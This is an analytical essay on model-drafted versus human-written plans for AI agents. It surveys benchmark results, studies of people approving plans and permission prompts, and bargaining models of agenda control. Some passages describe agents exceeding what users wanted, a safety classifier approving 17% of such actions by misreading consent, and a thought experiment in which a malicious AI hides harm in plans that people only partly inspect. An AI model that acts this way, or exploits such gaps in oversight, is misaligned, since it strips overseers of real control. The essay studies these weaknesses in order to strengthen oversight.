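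The handcrafted procedures may have done badly because they were too narrow. The handcrafted procedure for SQL, a language for querying databases, explains how to convert an unfamiliar database of one type into a structured file. The generated procedure is a general SQL reference, with sections on combining tables, speeding up slow queries and connecting from other programs. Models received these texts for a range of SQL tasks, and the general reference was more likely to contain something useful. It is also less like a plan, since it mostly lists techniques to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, which may also have favoured procedures written by a model, although two of the researchers reviewed every task.

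### Procedures revised after failures

In all the comparisons so far, the model wrote its text before anyone had tried using it. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) studied what happens when a model can learn from failed attempts. In their system, SkillPlumber, the model writes a procedure before attempting the task. If the attempt fails, a model call reviews the record and marks each instruction as followed, not followed, or not covered because the relevant situation never arose. The call is not given the result of the attempt.

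Another model then uses the marks, the record and limited feedback from the tests to diagnose the failure. A wrong instruction needs correcting, while a sound instruction that the agent skipped may only need clearer wording. The model also records a prediction of what the change will do, to compare with the next attempt. A fresh agent tries the task with the revised procedure, and the cycle repeats until an attempt passes, up to five times.

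The models' first-draft procedures barely changed how many tasks they solved, but the revised procedures helped much more. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 solved 88 with no procedure, 90 with its own first draft, and 143 after revision. Opus 4.8 went from 85 to 90 to 146, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 73 to 71 to 134.

Some of this improvement came from having more attempts. On the 87 tasks that Tan and colleagues took from SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 solved 35 with its first drafts and 59 after revision. When they ran the unrevised drafts five more times, 48 tasks passed at least once, so extra attempts could explain about half of the gain. The revised procedures were still more reliable. On the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first, Tan and colleagues ran each final procedure three more times. These solved 22 tasks per run on average, compared with 7 for the first drafts.

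Tan and colleagues didn't include human-written procedures in their main comparison, but their results can be roughly compared with Li and colleagues'. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 68% of the SkillsBench tasks with the revised procedures and, in Li and colleagues' tests, 66.5% with curated ones. The first figure counts a task as solved if any of up to six attempts passed, while the second is an average over single attempts. The model's instructions, which it could test and revise, therefore came close to the curated ones but probably didn't beat them.

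Tan and colleagues also deliberately revised and scored their procedures on the same tasks, because they were interested in procedures that people use repeatedly for one job. The clinic can't repeatedly retire its old database to find problems, though it could rehearse the migration on a copy. Lessons from old tasks may not carry over to a new one. Belikova and colleagues tested several methods for revising procedures from past runs. After learning from a single task, EvoSkill raised scores on the training material by 14.9 points but lowered scores on new tasks by 2.7 points. Hermes lowered scores on new tasks by 1.4 points after learning from one task, but raised them by 18 points after learning from five. When procedures for handling PDF files were revised for one role, results improved in that role and worsened in another.

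Feedback can improve human drafts too. When Belikova and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex revise the handcrafted procedures once, success rose by 3.7 to 6.7 points for three Qwen models. The revised procedures performed about as well as the generated ones for the same models, although they were tested on fewer tasks. They are hard to classify as human-authored or model-drafted, since a person chose the original steps and a model made the final changes.

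### Why the results differ

Access to feedback explains much of how well model-drafted plans perform. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models extract procedures from computer code and long documents, using five different methods. A single model then used the procedures on 187 tasks. On average, they made almost no difference. For tasks based on code, the success rate within three attempts was 13.8% without a procedure and 10.8% to 14.4% with one, depending on the method. For tasks based on documents, it was 23.4% without a procedure and 21.4% to 25.0% with one.

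Useful procedures did exist, however, because Zhou and colleagues accepted a task into their benchmark only if a model could solve it with a reference procedure. They had generated this procedure and then refined it using results from the test cases, which the models in the experiment never saw. Together with Tan and colleagues' results, this suggests that models often can't tell in advance which instructions will matter, but can find out by trying them.

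People may also have knowledge that a model lacks. In one SkillsBench task, the agent must identify flood risk from river flow records. The curated procedure names the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses and explains how to apply it. With this procedure, the average success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Li and colleagues found the largest gains in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller ones in software engineering and mathematics, where models already have knowledge of the usual methods. The clinic manager may have more private knowledge, for example that staff used the old "room" field to record cancellations, which no model could infer from the column names. But the manager could tell the model this and still let it draft the plan, so the advantage is in knowledge more than in planning.

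The quality of the human text matters as much as the model's. Li and colleagues chose procedures that scored in the top quarter of those available on their own quality measure. They also rejected tasks where the procedures made no measurable difference, which favoured the curated procedures. The researchers screened the task instructions for AI-written text, but the procedures came from public repositories as well as contributors' own experience, so some may not be fully human. Belikova and colleagues gave models handcrafted procedures that often covered only a small part of what the tasks required. Comparing a model's text with the best human text can easily give the opposite result from comparing it with human text that fits the task poorly.

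Even good human procedures sometimes made results worse, as the curated ones did on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. Some prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better approach that the model would have taken unprompted. Similarly, SWE-agent's standard plan sometimes led models to waste a run on a faulty test.

The effect of the drafting model's strength is less clear. In ProcLLM, a strong model wrote for weaker ones and its networks helped. In SkillsBench, agents wrote for other copies of themselves and success fell. But Zhou and colleagues found little benefit even when stronger models such as GPT-5 wrote for MiniMax-2.5. The fit between drafter and worker may also matter. When Opus 4.8 used procedures that GPT-5.5 had revised, it solved 17 of the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first. It solved 26 with procedures it had revised itself,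 and 9 with its own first drafts. A team that changes its model may therefore have to revise its plans again.

All of these experiments used models older than the best available in late 2026, and newer models may write better first drafts. On the evidence so far, an untested model draft does not reliably outperform a competent person's instructions, and it is often worse in specialist work. A draft that the model has revised against tests can be about as good as the person's instructions. Both findings are less certain for bounded designs, because only ProcLLM compared human and model plans in a system where code enforced the order of the steps.

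### An experiment with four arms

None of these studies measured everything in the parity ratio for both kinds of plan. Hsiao and colleagues had no single-call condition, and Belikova and colleagues' main comparison had no agent. Li and colleagues tested agents with different instructions, but not a fixed workflow. They also didn't test what happens to performance when a person must approve the model's draft before it runs. A more complete experiment would run four arms on the same tasks:

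1. A single model call attempts the whole task.
2. A person who knows the work writes a plan, and short model calls carry it out.
3. A model drafts the plan, a person approves, edits or rejects it, and short model calls carry it out.
4. An autonomous agent attempts the task.

The same model should draft the model's plan and carry out the tasks in every arm, so that the model's plan doesn't benefit from a stronger author. The same code should enforce both plans. The human planner and the model should start with the same facts, including private ones like the clinic's odd use of the room field, and have the same chance to practise. If the model can revise its draft after five trial runs, the person should be able to do so too. The final test should use new tasks. Computing budgets should also match, including the number of attempts.

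The researchers should also run each model draft as it was before human review. If the approved version does better, the approver improved the plan. If the two perform equally well, approval may still have made the plan safer, but the researchers couldn't tell from success rates alone.

Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose the human plan solves 50% of tasks and the model's plan solves 56%, as in the earlier example. If each arm used a separate set of tasks, it would need about 1,080 tasks, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks in every arm would normally reduce that number, but the 43 trips in the Travel Planner test would still be far too few.

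Model drafting could spread even if the experiment found no difference in success. Zhong and colleagues describe building workflows by hand as slow, costly and prone to error, and a model can draft one in minutes. If both kinds of plan had an R close to 1, the reason to let models write them would be to save people time, and a designer could weigh that against whatever safety the human author provides.

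## What people do when asked to approve a drafted plan

A model's draft could save the clinic manager an afternoon of planning, and nothing would run without the manager's approval. How much safety the approval step adds depends on which drafts the manager rejects. The rejection rate is the share of all proposals that people refuse, while the detection rate is the share of harmful or flawed proposals that they refuse. A company can easily measure the rejection rate because its software can record every refusal, but measuring the detection rate also requires knowing which proposals were harmful or flawed.

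### What approval sets in motion

Coding agents offer a common example of the approval step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "plan mode" in which the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, in most sessions the agent can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. The user can respond in three ways:

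- Approve the plan and let the agent work in "auto mode", where a second model, called a classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user.
- Approve the plan but review each edit by hand.
- Choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change.

The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar step in the company's coding agent. xAI recommends it for unclear requirements and major restructuring, and suggests skipping it for obvious fixes.

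In Claude Code, approving a plan also determines how closely the user will supervise the work. The agent still chooses its own actions as it carries out the plan, so it is less constrained than it would be in a bounded design.

Suppose the clinic manager approves the seven-step draft and picks auto mode. When the agent reaches the seventh step, the classifier decides whether the migration script gets permanent administrator access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. An approved plan that lists the access as step seven could plausibly be treated as consent too. If so, a bad step that the manager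 misses is also more likely to get past the classifier.

### An experiment with plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people review drafted plans. The study's assistant drafted a plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulation. It turned each main step into a single action, such as one currency purchase, which makes the system fairly close to a bounded design. The drafts were flawed for the three tasks that people considered riskier (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

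The currency task had the clearest flaw. The user wanted two exchanges, but the draft put both into one step. Each step could trigger only one action, so the assistant always missed an exchange. A tutorial had warned participants about this kind of mistake.

The researchers recruited participants online, and 248 remained after attention checks and other exclusions. About half could add, delete, split or rewrite steps, while the others had to accept the draft as it was. In each half, some participants supervised the execution and could approve, correct or replace each action. The rest let it run automatically. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

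All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The answers of those who couldn't edit the plans are the easiest to interpret, because they all judged the same drafts. On average, about 13% of them distrusted a flawed plan, with a range of 3% to 21% depending on the task and group, and they distrusted correct plans just as often. Even for the currency draft, which never worked without editing, only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it. Across all participants, trust in a plan correlated at only 0.06 with its quality, compared with −0.29 with how risky the task seemed. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were plausible. The plans all had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

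The table shows how often each group got a correct result:

| Task | Draft | No involvement | Supervised execution | Could edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
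| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the currency plans but made some good plans worse. On the alarm task, people who could edit a correct draft did significantly worse than those who couldn't. Average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Supervising the execution helped most on the trip task, where the plan was sound but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Overall, neither editing plans nor supervising their execution significantly improved results or made people better at judging which plans or results to trust. People who could edit the plans were less confident in them and found the work more mentally demanding. One participant found the planning stage hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

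A few features of the study limit what it shows about approval. Participants could not refuse a plan outright, so their distrust was only a stated opinion. Some of the flaws were minor. The credit card draft led to the right result 78% of the time with no human help, so trusting it was often reasonable. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and it failed on about a third of the tasks even when it had a high-quality plan. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in its drafts, which would give people less to fix and more good plans that they could make worse. But the remaining mistakes might be harder to see.

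### Planted flaws and reasonable processes

A more direct way to measure detection is to plant flaws in plans and see who finds them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues did this with 214 people and five writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For each task, participants saw a plan by GPT-4o and the text the model had written from it. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw: a wrong step in analyzing product reviews, a missing step in tidying meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary. Each flaw carried over into the text. Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the problem. Feedback was generally less accurate on tasks with flawed plans than on tasks with sound ones.

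Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested whether a prompt could make people review plans more carefully. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no prompt.

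Even this result is uncertain, because a statistical model in the appendix reverses the order, with accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for people with no prompt. The reversal would make sense if the model measured errors instead of correct answers, but Ghosh and colleagues describe it as a model of accuracy. The experiment gives little reason to think that such prompts work better than ordinary review, though other interfaces for joint planning might.

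It also can't provide a detection rate for plans alone, because participants judged the plan and the finished text together. Someone who approves a plan before the work begins has no finished text to check. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four began with the plan, while five went first to the text and three used the plan mainly for reference.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. In the first study, users could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and check the final answer. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 attempts that ran to completion, 10 ended with a wrong answer.

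In the second study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the summary that focused most on the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. The studies were small and mostly concerned records of completed actions. But a plan awaiting approval describes only a process, so the person approving it has little else to judge.

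Experienced users also rely on plans for reassurance. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. Many put real effort into planning by questioning the agent about its choices, asking for revisions and sometimes writing the most important code themselves. Several then treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done, instead of reading all the code. One developer looked at the plan and the outcome but said, "I don't care what it does in between."

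This habit is risky with autonomous agents, which often depart from their plans, as Liu and colleagues found. It makes more sense in a bounded design, where code enforces the order of the steps.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers tended to trust an agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One said they usually had to trust the model when the agent used a software library they had never worked with. The clinic manager may be in the same position. If they know the appointment records well but have never managed database permissions, they could correct the second step of the draft and still have no opinion about the seventh.

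### Refusals of plans and of commands

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action. The company had earlier reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, so the exact figure varies, but users approve nearly all of them.

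Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is probably right, but the 39% doesn't show how many bad plans they catch. Users refuse a plan in Claude Code by choosing to keep planning, so a rejection may mean only that they want a different file name or have thought of another requirement. People may also use plan mode mostly for unclear tasks, as xAI advises, and the first plans for those tasks are likely to need changes. The announcement doesn't report what was wrong with the rejected plans, or whether the approved ones were any better.

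Anthropic has measured how often people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused six that it missed.

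Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the results supported a decision to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. People may be more careful with their own projects, although the 97% approval rate among real users doesn't suggest much scrutiny. The most important limitation for plans is that the planted items were single commands. A person who approves one plan before a migration may read it properly, because they have not just clicked through 50 prompts. Someone who approves dozens of plans a week might become as careless as the testers, but the study doesn't cover this.

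As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either used a mode that bypasses approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on individual and team subscriptions. As people stop approving individual actions, more depends on what they notice in the plan.

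### Why rejection is not detection

A simple formula shows what a high rejection rate can and can't achieve. Let f be the share of drafts that are harmful, d the detection rate, and r the rejection rate for harmless drafts. The harmful share among approved plans is then

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

The top line is the share of all drafts that are harmful and get approved. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless and get approved.

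Suppose that models produce 1,000 drafts, of which 50 (5%) are harmful. Approvers refuse 39% of the harmless drafts and approve about 580. If they catch harmful drafts at the rate that Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they refuse about seven and approve 43. Harmful plans then make up 6.9% of the approved drafts, up from 5% of the originals. If the approvers caught 80% of the harmful drafts instead, they would approve only 10, and the harmful share would fall to 1.7%.

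Review multiplies the odds that a plan is harmful by (1 − d)/(1 − r), where d is the share of harmful drafts that approvers refuse and r is the share of harmless drafts they refuse. An approved plan is therefore less likely to be harmful than an unreviewed draft only if d is greater than r. Approvers who refuse 39% of harmless drafts have to refuse more than 39% of harmful ones to meet this condition.

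The table applies the formula to several combinations, always assuming that 5% of proposals are harmful. The numbers are illustrative because none of these studies measured the share of harmful drafts, and most rows combine rates from different groups of people.

| Assumed behaviour of approvers | d | r | Harmful share after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust sound and flawed plans equally, as in He and colleagues' experiment | 13% | 13% | 5.0% |
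| Refuse few commands, but catch some dangerous ones | 13.6% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Refuse few commands, and have already seen 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 4.9% |
| Refuse many plans, but catch few harmful ones | 13.6% | 39% | 6.9% |
| Refuse many plans, and catch a third of harmful ones | 33% | 39% | 5.5% |
| Refuse many plans, and catch most harmful ones | 80% | 39% | 1.7% |

In these examples, people who approve 97% of harmless commands filter slightly better than people who refuse 39% of harmless plans, when both groups catch harmful ones at the same rate. The actual detection rate of plan mode users is unknown, so the examples don't show that they are worse at filtering. Someone who reads plans closely enough to reject them so often may well notice more than 13.6% of the dangerous steps.

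The one-third figure in the fifth row comes from scientific peer review, where experts have more time and more reason to look for mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI in research, describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a manuscript. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly. Checking a paper differs from checking a plan, but the results suggest that even careful experts could fall short of 39%.

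The example uses Anthropic's 39% for r, although the 39% covers all plans and r covers only harmless ones. This simplification makes little difference. If 39% is the overall rate, the harmful share among approved plans in the first calculation is 7.1% instead of 6.9%.

What happens after a refusal matters more. If approvers drop the plans they refuse, any detection is useful, because 43 harmful plans go ahead instead of 50. But the clinic still needs to move its records, so the manager will ask for another draft. If each new draft were independent of the last and the manager kept asking until one seemed acceptable, the chance that the final plan was harmful would be the 6.9% from the formula, which is higher than if the manager had approved the first draft unread.

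Real drafts depend on one another because the model revises them in response to the user's comments. Leaving aside any bargaining over the next draft, this could help or hurt. Each round gives the manager another chance to notice the seventh step. But if the manager objects only to how the second step matches the old "room" field, the model may correct that and keep the seventh step's request for permanent administrator access. The refusal would count towards the 39% even though the harmful step hadn't changed.

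### Who made the planning decisions

Researchers can also study approval by estimating how much of the final plan came from the person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimates that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution includes which files to change and what code to write.

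A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default, produced these figures from session transcripts. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each to the user or Claude. The researchers then averaged the users' shares across sessions. They excluded most automated use, in which no person takes part.

The researchers acknowledge that this kind of measurement is hard to validate. Their classifiers agreed with a stronger model on a majority of sessions, but many transcripts may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Sessions also varied a good deal around the averages. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per user message, compared with about 8 when the user kept most of the execution decisions.

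The bigger problem with model-drafted plans is that each decision can be credited to only one party. If the agent suggests three ways to move the appointment records and the manager picks the second, the manager has chosen from options the model supplied. If the manager approves all seven steps with a single "yes", a classifier could reasonably credit the manager with seven planning decisions or with none. The reported shares don't separate steps that users thought of from steps they accepted.

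A transcript may also begin after much of the planning is done. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had an agent research a problem, questioned it until there was enough context, and then had a final agent write the prompt for the coding agent. That prompt would appear in the coding session as the user's own message, so a classifier reading only that session would probably credit the user with any decisions in it.

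## How much control passes to whoever drafts the plan

When the clinic manager approves seven steps with a single "yes", the transcript can't show whose plan it really was. Since the 1970s, political scientists and economists have studied whose wishes the outcome reflects in a similar situation, where one party makes the proposals and another can only accept or refuse them. Their models simplify a great deal, but they show what makes a drafter's position stronger or weaker.

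### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local referendums on public spending. A school board or public agency proposes a budget, and residents can vote only yes or no. If they vote no, spending reverts to a level usually set by law, which may be last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal called the proposing body the agenda setter. They assumed that it wanted the largest budget it could get and knew exactly what voters would accept.

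One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a replacement cheaper than the one that passes.

The clinic's migration gives a numerical example of the same logic. Suppose an outside consultant drafts the plan and wants to keep some access to the new database because it brings in further work. The manager would ideally give the consultant 0 units of lasting access, and each unit the plan grants lowers its value to the manager by 1. Not migrating at all would leave the manager 4 units of value worse off than migrating and granting no lasting access.

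The manager would like the plan to contain 0, but considers not migrating as bad as a plan containing 4. If the consultant favours 3, the plan will contain 3, because the manager prefers that to not migrating. If the consultant favours 6, the manager would refuse 6, so the consultant proposes 4. That leaves the manager no better off than not migrating, but by the model's convention the manager accepts. If the old database is about to fail, and not migrating would be as bad as a plan containing 8, the consultant can get the full 6.

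The manager could have refused in all three cases but never did. A setter who knows what the other side will accept doesn't make offers that will be rejected, so the rejection rate is zero however much control the setter has.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off when an agency may raise some tax without asking them, though they admitted this seemed perverse. The reason is that a "no" vote then leaves voters with a modest service instead of none. For the same reason, they thought that making agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years might strengthen the agencies. Similarly, the clinic manager can more easily refuse a plan if the old database can run for another year.

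### The option of writing one's own plan

Voters in the setter model can't put forward a budget of their own, but the manager may be able to write a migration plan. Suppose this plan would leave no lasting access and would cost the manager *c* in time and effort. The manager will now refuse any draft that is worse than writing the plan, as well as any draft that is worse than not migrating. The access in the approved plan is

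x = min(t, s, c)

where *t* is the amount the consultant favours, *s* is the cost of not migrating, and *c* is the cost of writing a plan.

| Consultant favours (t) | Cost of not migrating (s) | Cost of writing a plan (c) | Access in the approved plan (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Manager can't write one | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | Manager can't write one | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | Manager can't write one | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
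| 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The manager doesn't write a plan in any of these cases, but being able to write one forces the consultant to offer something better. If the manager gets out of practice and *c* rises from 1 to 3, the consultant can ask for three times as much access. The clinic's records would still show one draft and one approval each time.

This extension applies the setter model to a new case and is not a published finding about AI. Romer and Rosenthal came closest to it in a note saying that their framework suited popular initiatives in California because new alternatives there were costly to produce. The value of *c* should also include any harm from the manager's own mistakes. If the manager's plan would probably lose some appointments, writing it is a weaker alternative than it would be if *c* counted only the hours spent writing.

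Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, model decision-making using "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a question between them, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They identify three ways people could lose control: fewer people could hold decision-making roles, AI systems could gain decision-making power of their own, or AI systems could shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. They call the third "AI agenda control", and a model that drafts plans for approval would be an example. They recommend that organisations keep the expertise they would need to take decisions back. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warned that people who were offered control again might no longer have the skills to use it. The setter model suggests that losing those skills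 would matter earlier, while people still had the right to refuse.

### When the drafter has to guess

Real drafters rarely know exactly what an approver will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who is unsure which proposals the other side would veto. The proposer can offer a menu instead of a single plan, and the other side can pick any item or reject them all.

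Suppose the consultant wants to move all of the clinic's old records, and the manager's ideal share is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The consultant's loss is the square of the distance between the share moved and 1. The best single offer is to move two thirds of the records. The manager refuses it whenever their ideal share is below one third, and the consultant's average loss is 0.41. If the consultant instead lets the manager choose any share, the manager always gets their ideal and the consultant's average loss falls to 0.33.

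Uncertainty can therefore take away much of a drafter's power. However, Kartik and colleagues found that the proposer offers less choice when the other side is more likely to agree with it, because it then worries less about a veto. The model concerns people who know what they want and refuse what they don't, but an approver who accepts nearly everything out of habit would presumably have the same effect, since the proposer has little reason to prepare alternatives for someone who takes the first draft.

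Repeated proposals raise a different problem when a committee votes on them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. If the voters' preferences meet a condition called manipulability, the setter always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting point. Different majorities can pass successive proposals, and each proposal can hurt someone whose vote it doesn't need. The result doesn't carry over to a single approver, because a manager who accepts only improvements, and recognises them correctly, can't end up worse off than at the start.

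Recognising improvements may be the harder part. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters know more about the current situation than about the proposal and aren't sure what the setter wants. The clinic manager, who knows the old database but not how permissions work, is in a similar position. If they place a draft at 1 on the scale when it is at 5, being able to write a plan at a cost of 3 won't protect them.

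### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) presented a theory centred on information. They defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions suggest.

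In their model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look identical at first, including some very bad ones. Each can investigate. The principal learns what all the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. A principal who knows the projects picks their own favourite. A principal who doesn't know them approves the agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

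E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where *B* is the value to the principal of the principal's favourite project. The parameter α measures how well the two sides' interests match. It is the share of *B* that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite.

Suppose a manager has formal authority over every migration plan but only a 20% chance of understanding the options, while the drafter has a 90% chance. The manager then chooses the plan in 20% of cases. The drafter in effect chooses it in the 72% of cases where only the drafter understands the options (0.8 × 0.9). In the other 8%, neither does, and no plan goes ahead.

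The model also shows how hard a sensible principal will investigate. The benefit of a higher chance of being informed is (1 − αe)B, which falls as the agent becomes better informed or more closely aligned with the principal. If α and *e* are both 0.5, the benefit is 0.75B. If α rises to 0.9 and *e* to 0.95, it drops to about 0.15B. A manager with an excellent drafter therefore has only about a fifth as much reason to check its work, so control passes to the drafter without anyone being careless.

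This is reasonable if the manager has the right value for α, but the manager has to estimate it, probably from earlier drafts. A drafter that did well on routine migrations may do worse on an unusual one, and by then the manager has good reason to stop checking closely.

The drafter also gains control when the principal supervises many agents, and so has less time for each, or when the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with a short deadline makes only a quick check before approving. For example, a clinic whose old database loses technical support on Friday has less time to read the plan and a worse fallback if it rejects the plan.

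### Why principals give up control anyway

Aghion and Tirole argued that a principal can benefit from losing control. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a principal who interferes less may get better proposals. Sometimes the principal does better by handing over the formal right to decide as well.

For instance, suppose that a principal who keeps authority is informed 40% of the time and the agent 50%. If the principal hands over the decision, the agent works harder and is informed 90% of the time, while the principal stops investigating. With α at 0.8, keeping authority is worth 0.64B and handing it over is worth 0.72B. With α at 0.5, the values are 0.55B and 0.45B, so the principal should keep authority. These figures leave out the effort of investigating, and including it would make handing over somewhat more attractive.

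The argument about initiative is weaker for an AI drafter. An employee may put less work into a proposal that the boss will probably overrule, but there is no obvious reason why a model given the same request and files either way would do so. A clinic can therefore keep the right to refuse a model's plan without making the drafts worse. Letting the model draft still saves the manager time and makes use of the model's information.

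The greater concern may be whether the person still makes the effort to evaluate the options. Athey, Bryan and Gans's *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* adapted this theory to an organisation that can give a decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choice may match the organisation's interests better, but a person without authority has less reason to learn what the options are worth. An organisation that wants that effort is more likely to let the person decide, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. An approver falls somewhere between the two cases, because they have the formal right to decide but the drafter is good enough that studying the options seems unnecessary.

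More recent work applies the distinction to AI. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system can gain real authority over a decision by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still approve it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly argues that in research, whoever selects the hypotheses and evidence can shape a decision without any right to approve it. It counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

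Aghion and Tirole's theory also suggests that an approver can use formal authority without understanding everything. They consider a case in which one project would harm the principal and the agent can provide verifiable proof. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful project. The clinic manager could likewise demand evidence that every permission in the plan expires. The manager would need to know that lasting permissions are dangerous, but not how to manage a database.

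Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest, as one method, counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate, but they warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect the superior to reject. A low rejection rate could mean that the drafter has learned what the approver wants, or that the approver accepts whatever the drafter proposes.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

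An AI model can write a hundred drafts almost as easily as one. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the approver always recognises the best option and benefits from a wider choice. An approver who sometimes misjudges drafts faces a risk that Stuart Armstrong described in a 2014 thought experiment about "siren worlds".

Armstrong imagined a malicious superintelligent AI whose only freedom is to design possible futures for people to inspect. If people approve one, the AI must carry it out honestly. But a future is far too complicated for people to inspect completely, so the AI can design one that seems irresistible and hide suffering in the parts they won't inspect.

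Siren worlds, which are terrible futures that look attractive, are possible whether or not an AI or anyone else designs them, so a wide enough search for the most attractive future could find one. It could also find what Armstrong called "marketing worlds", which contain no deliberately hidden evil but rank highest because they impress the inspector so well. Armstrong considered the objection that good futures should be more common than siren worlds, since it is easier for a future to be good than to be terrible and conceal it. This doesn't help much against marketing worlds, because a merely good future will seldom be the one that looks best.

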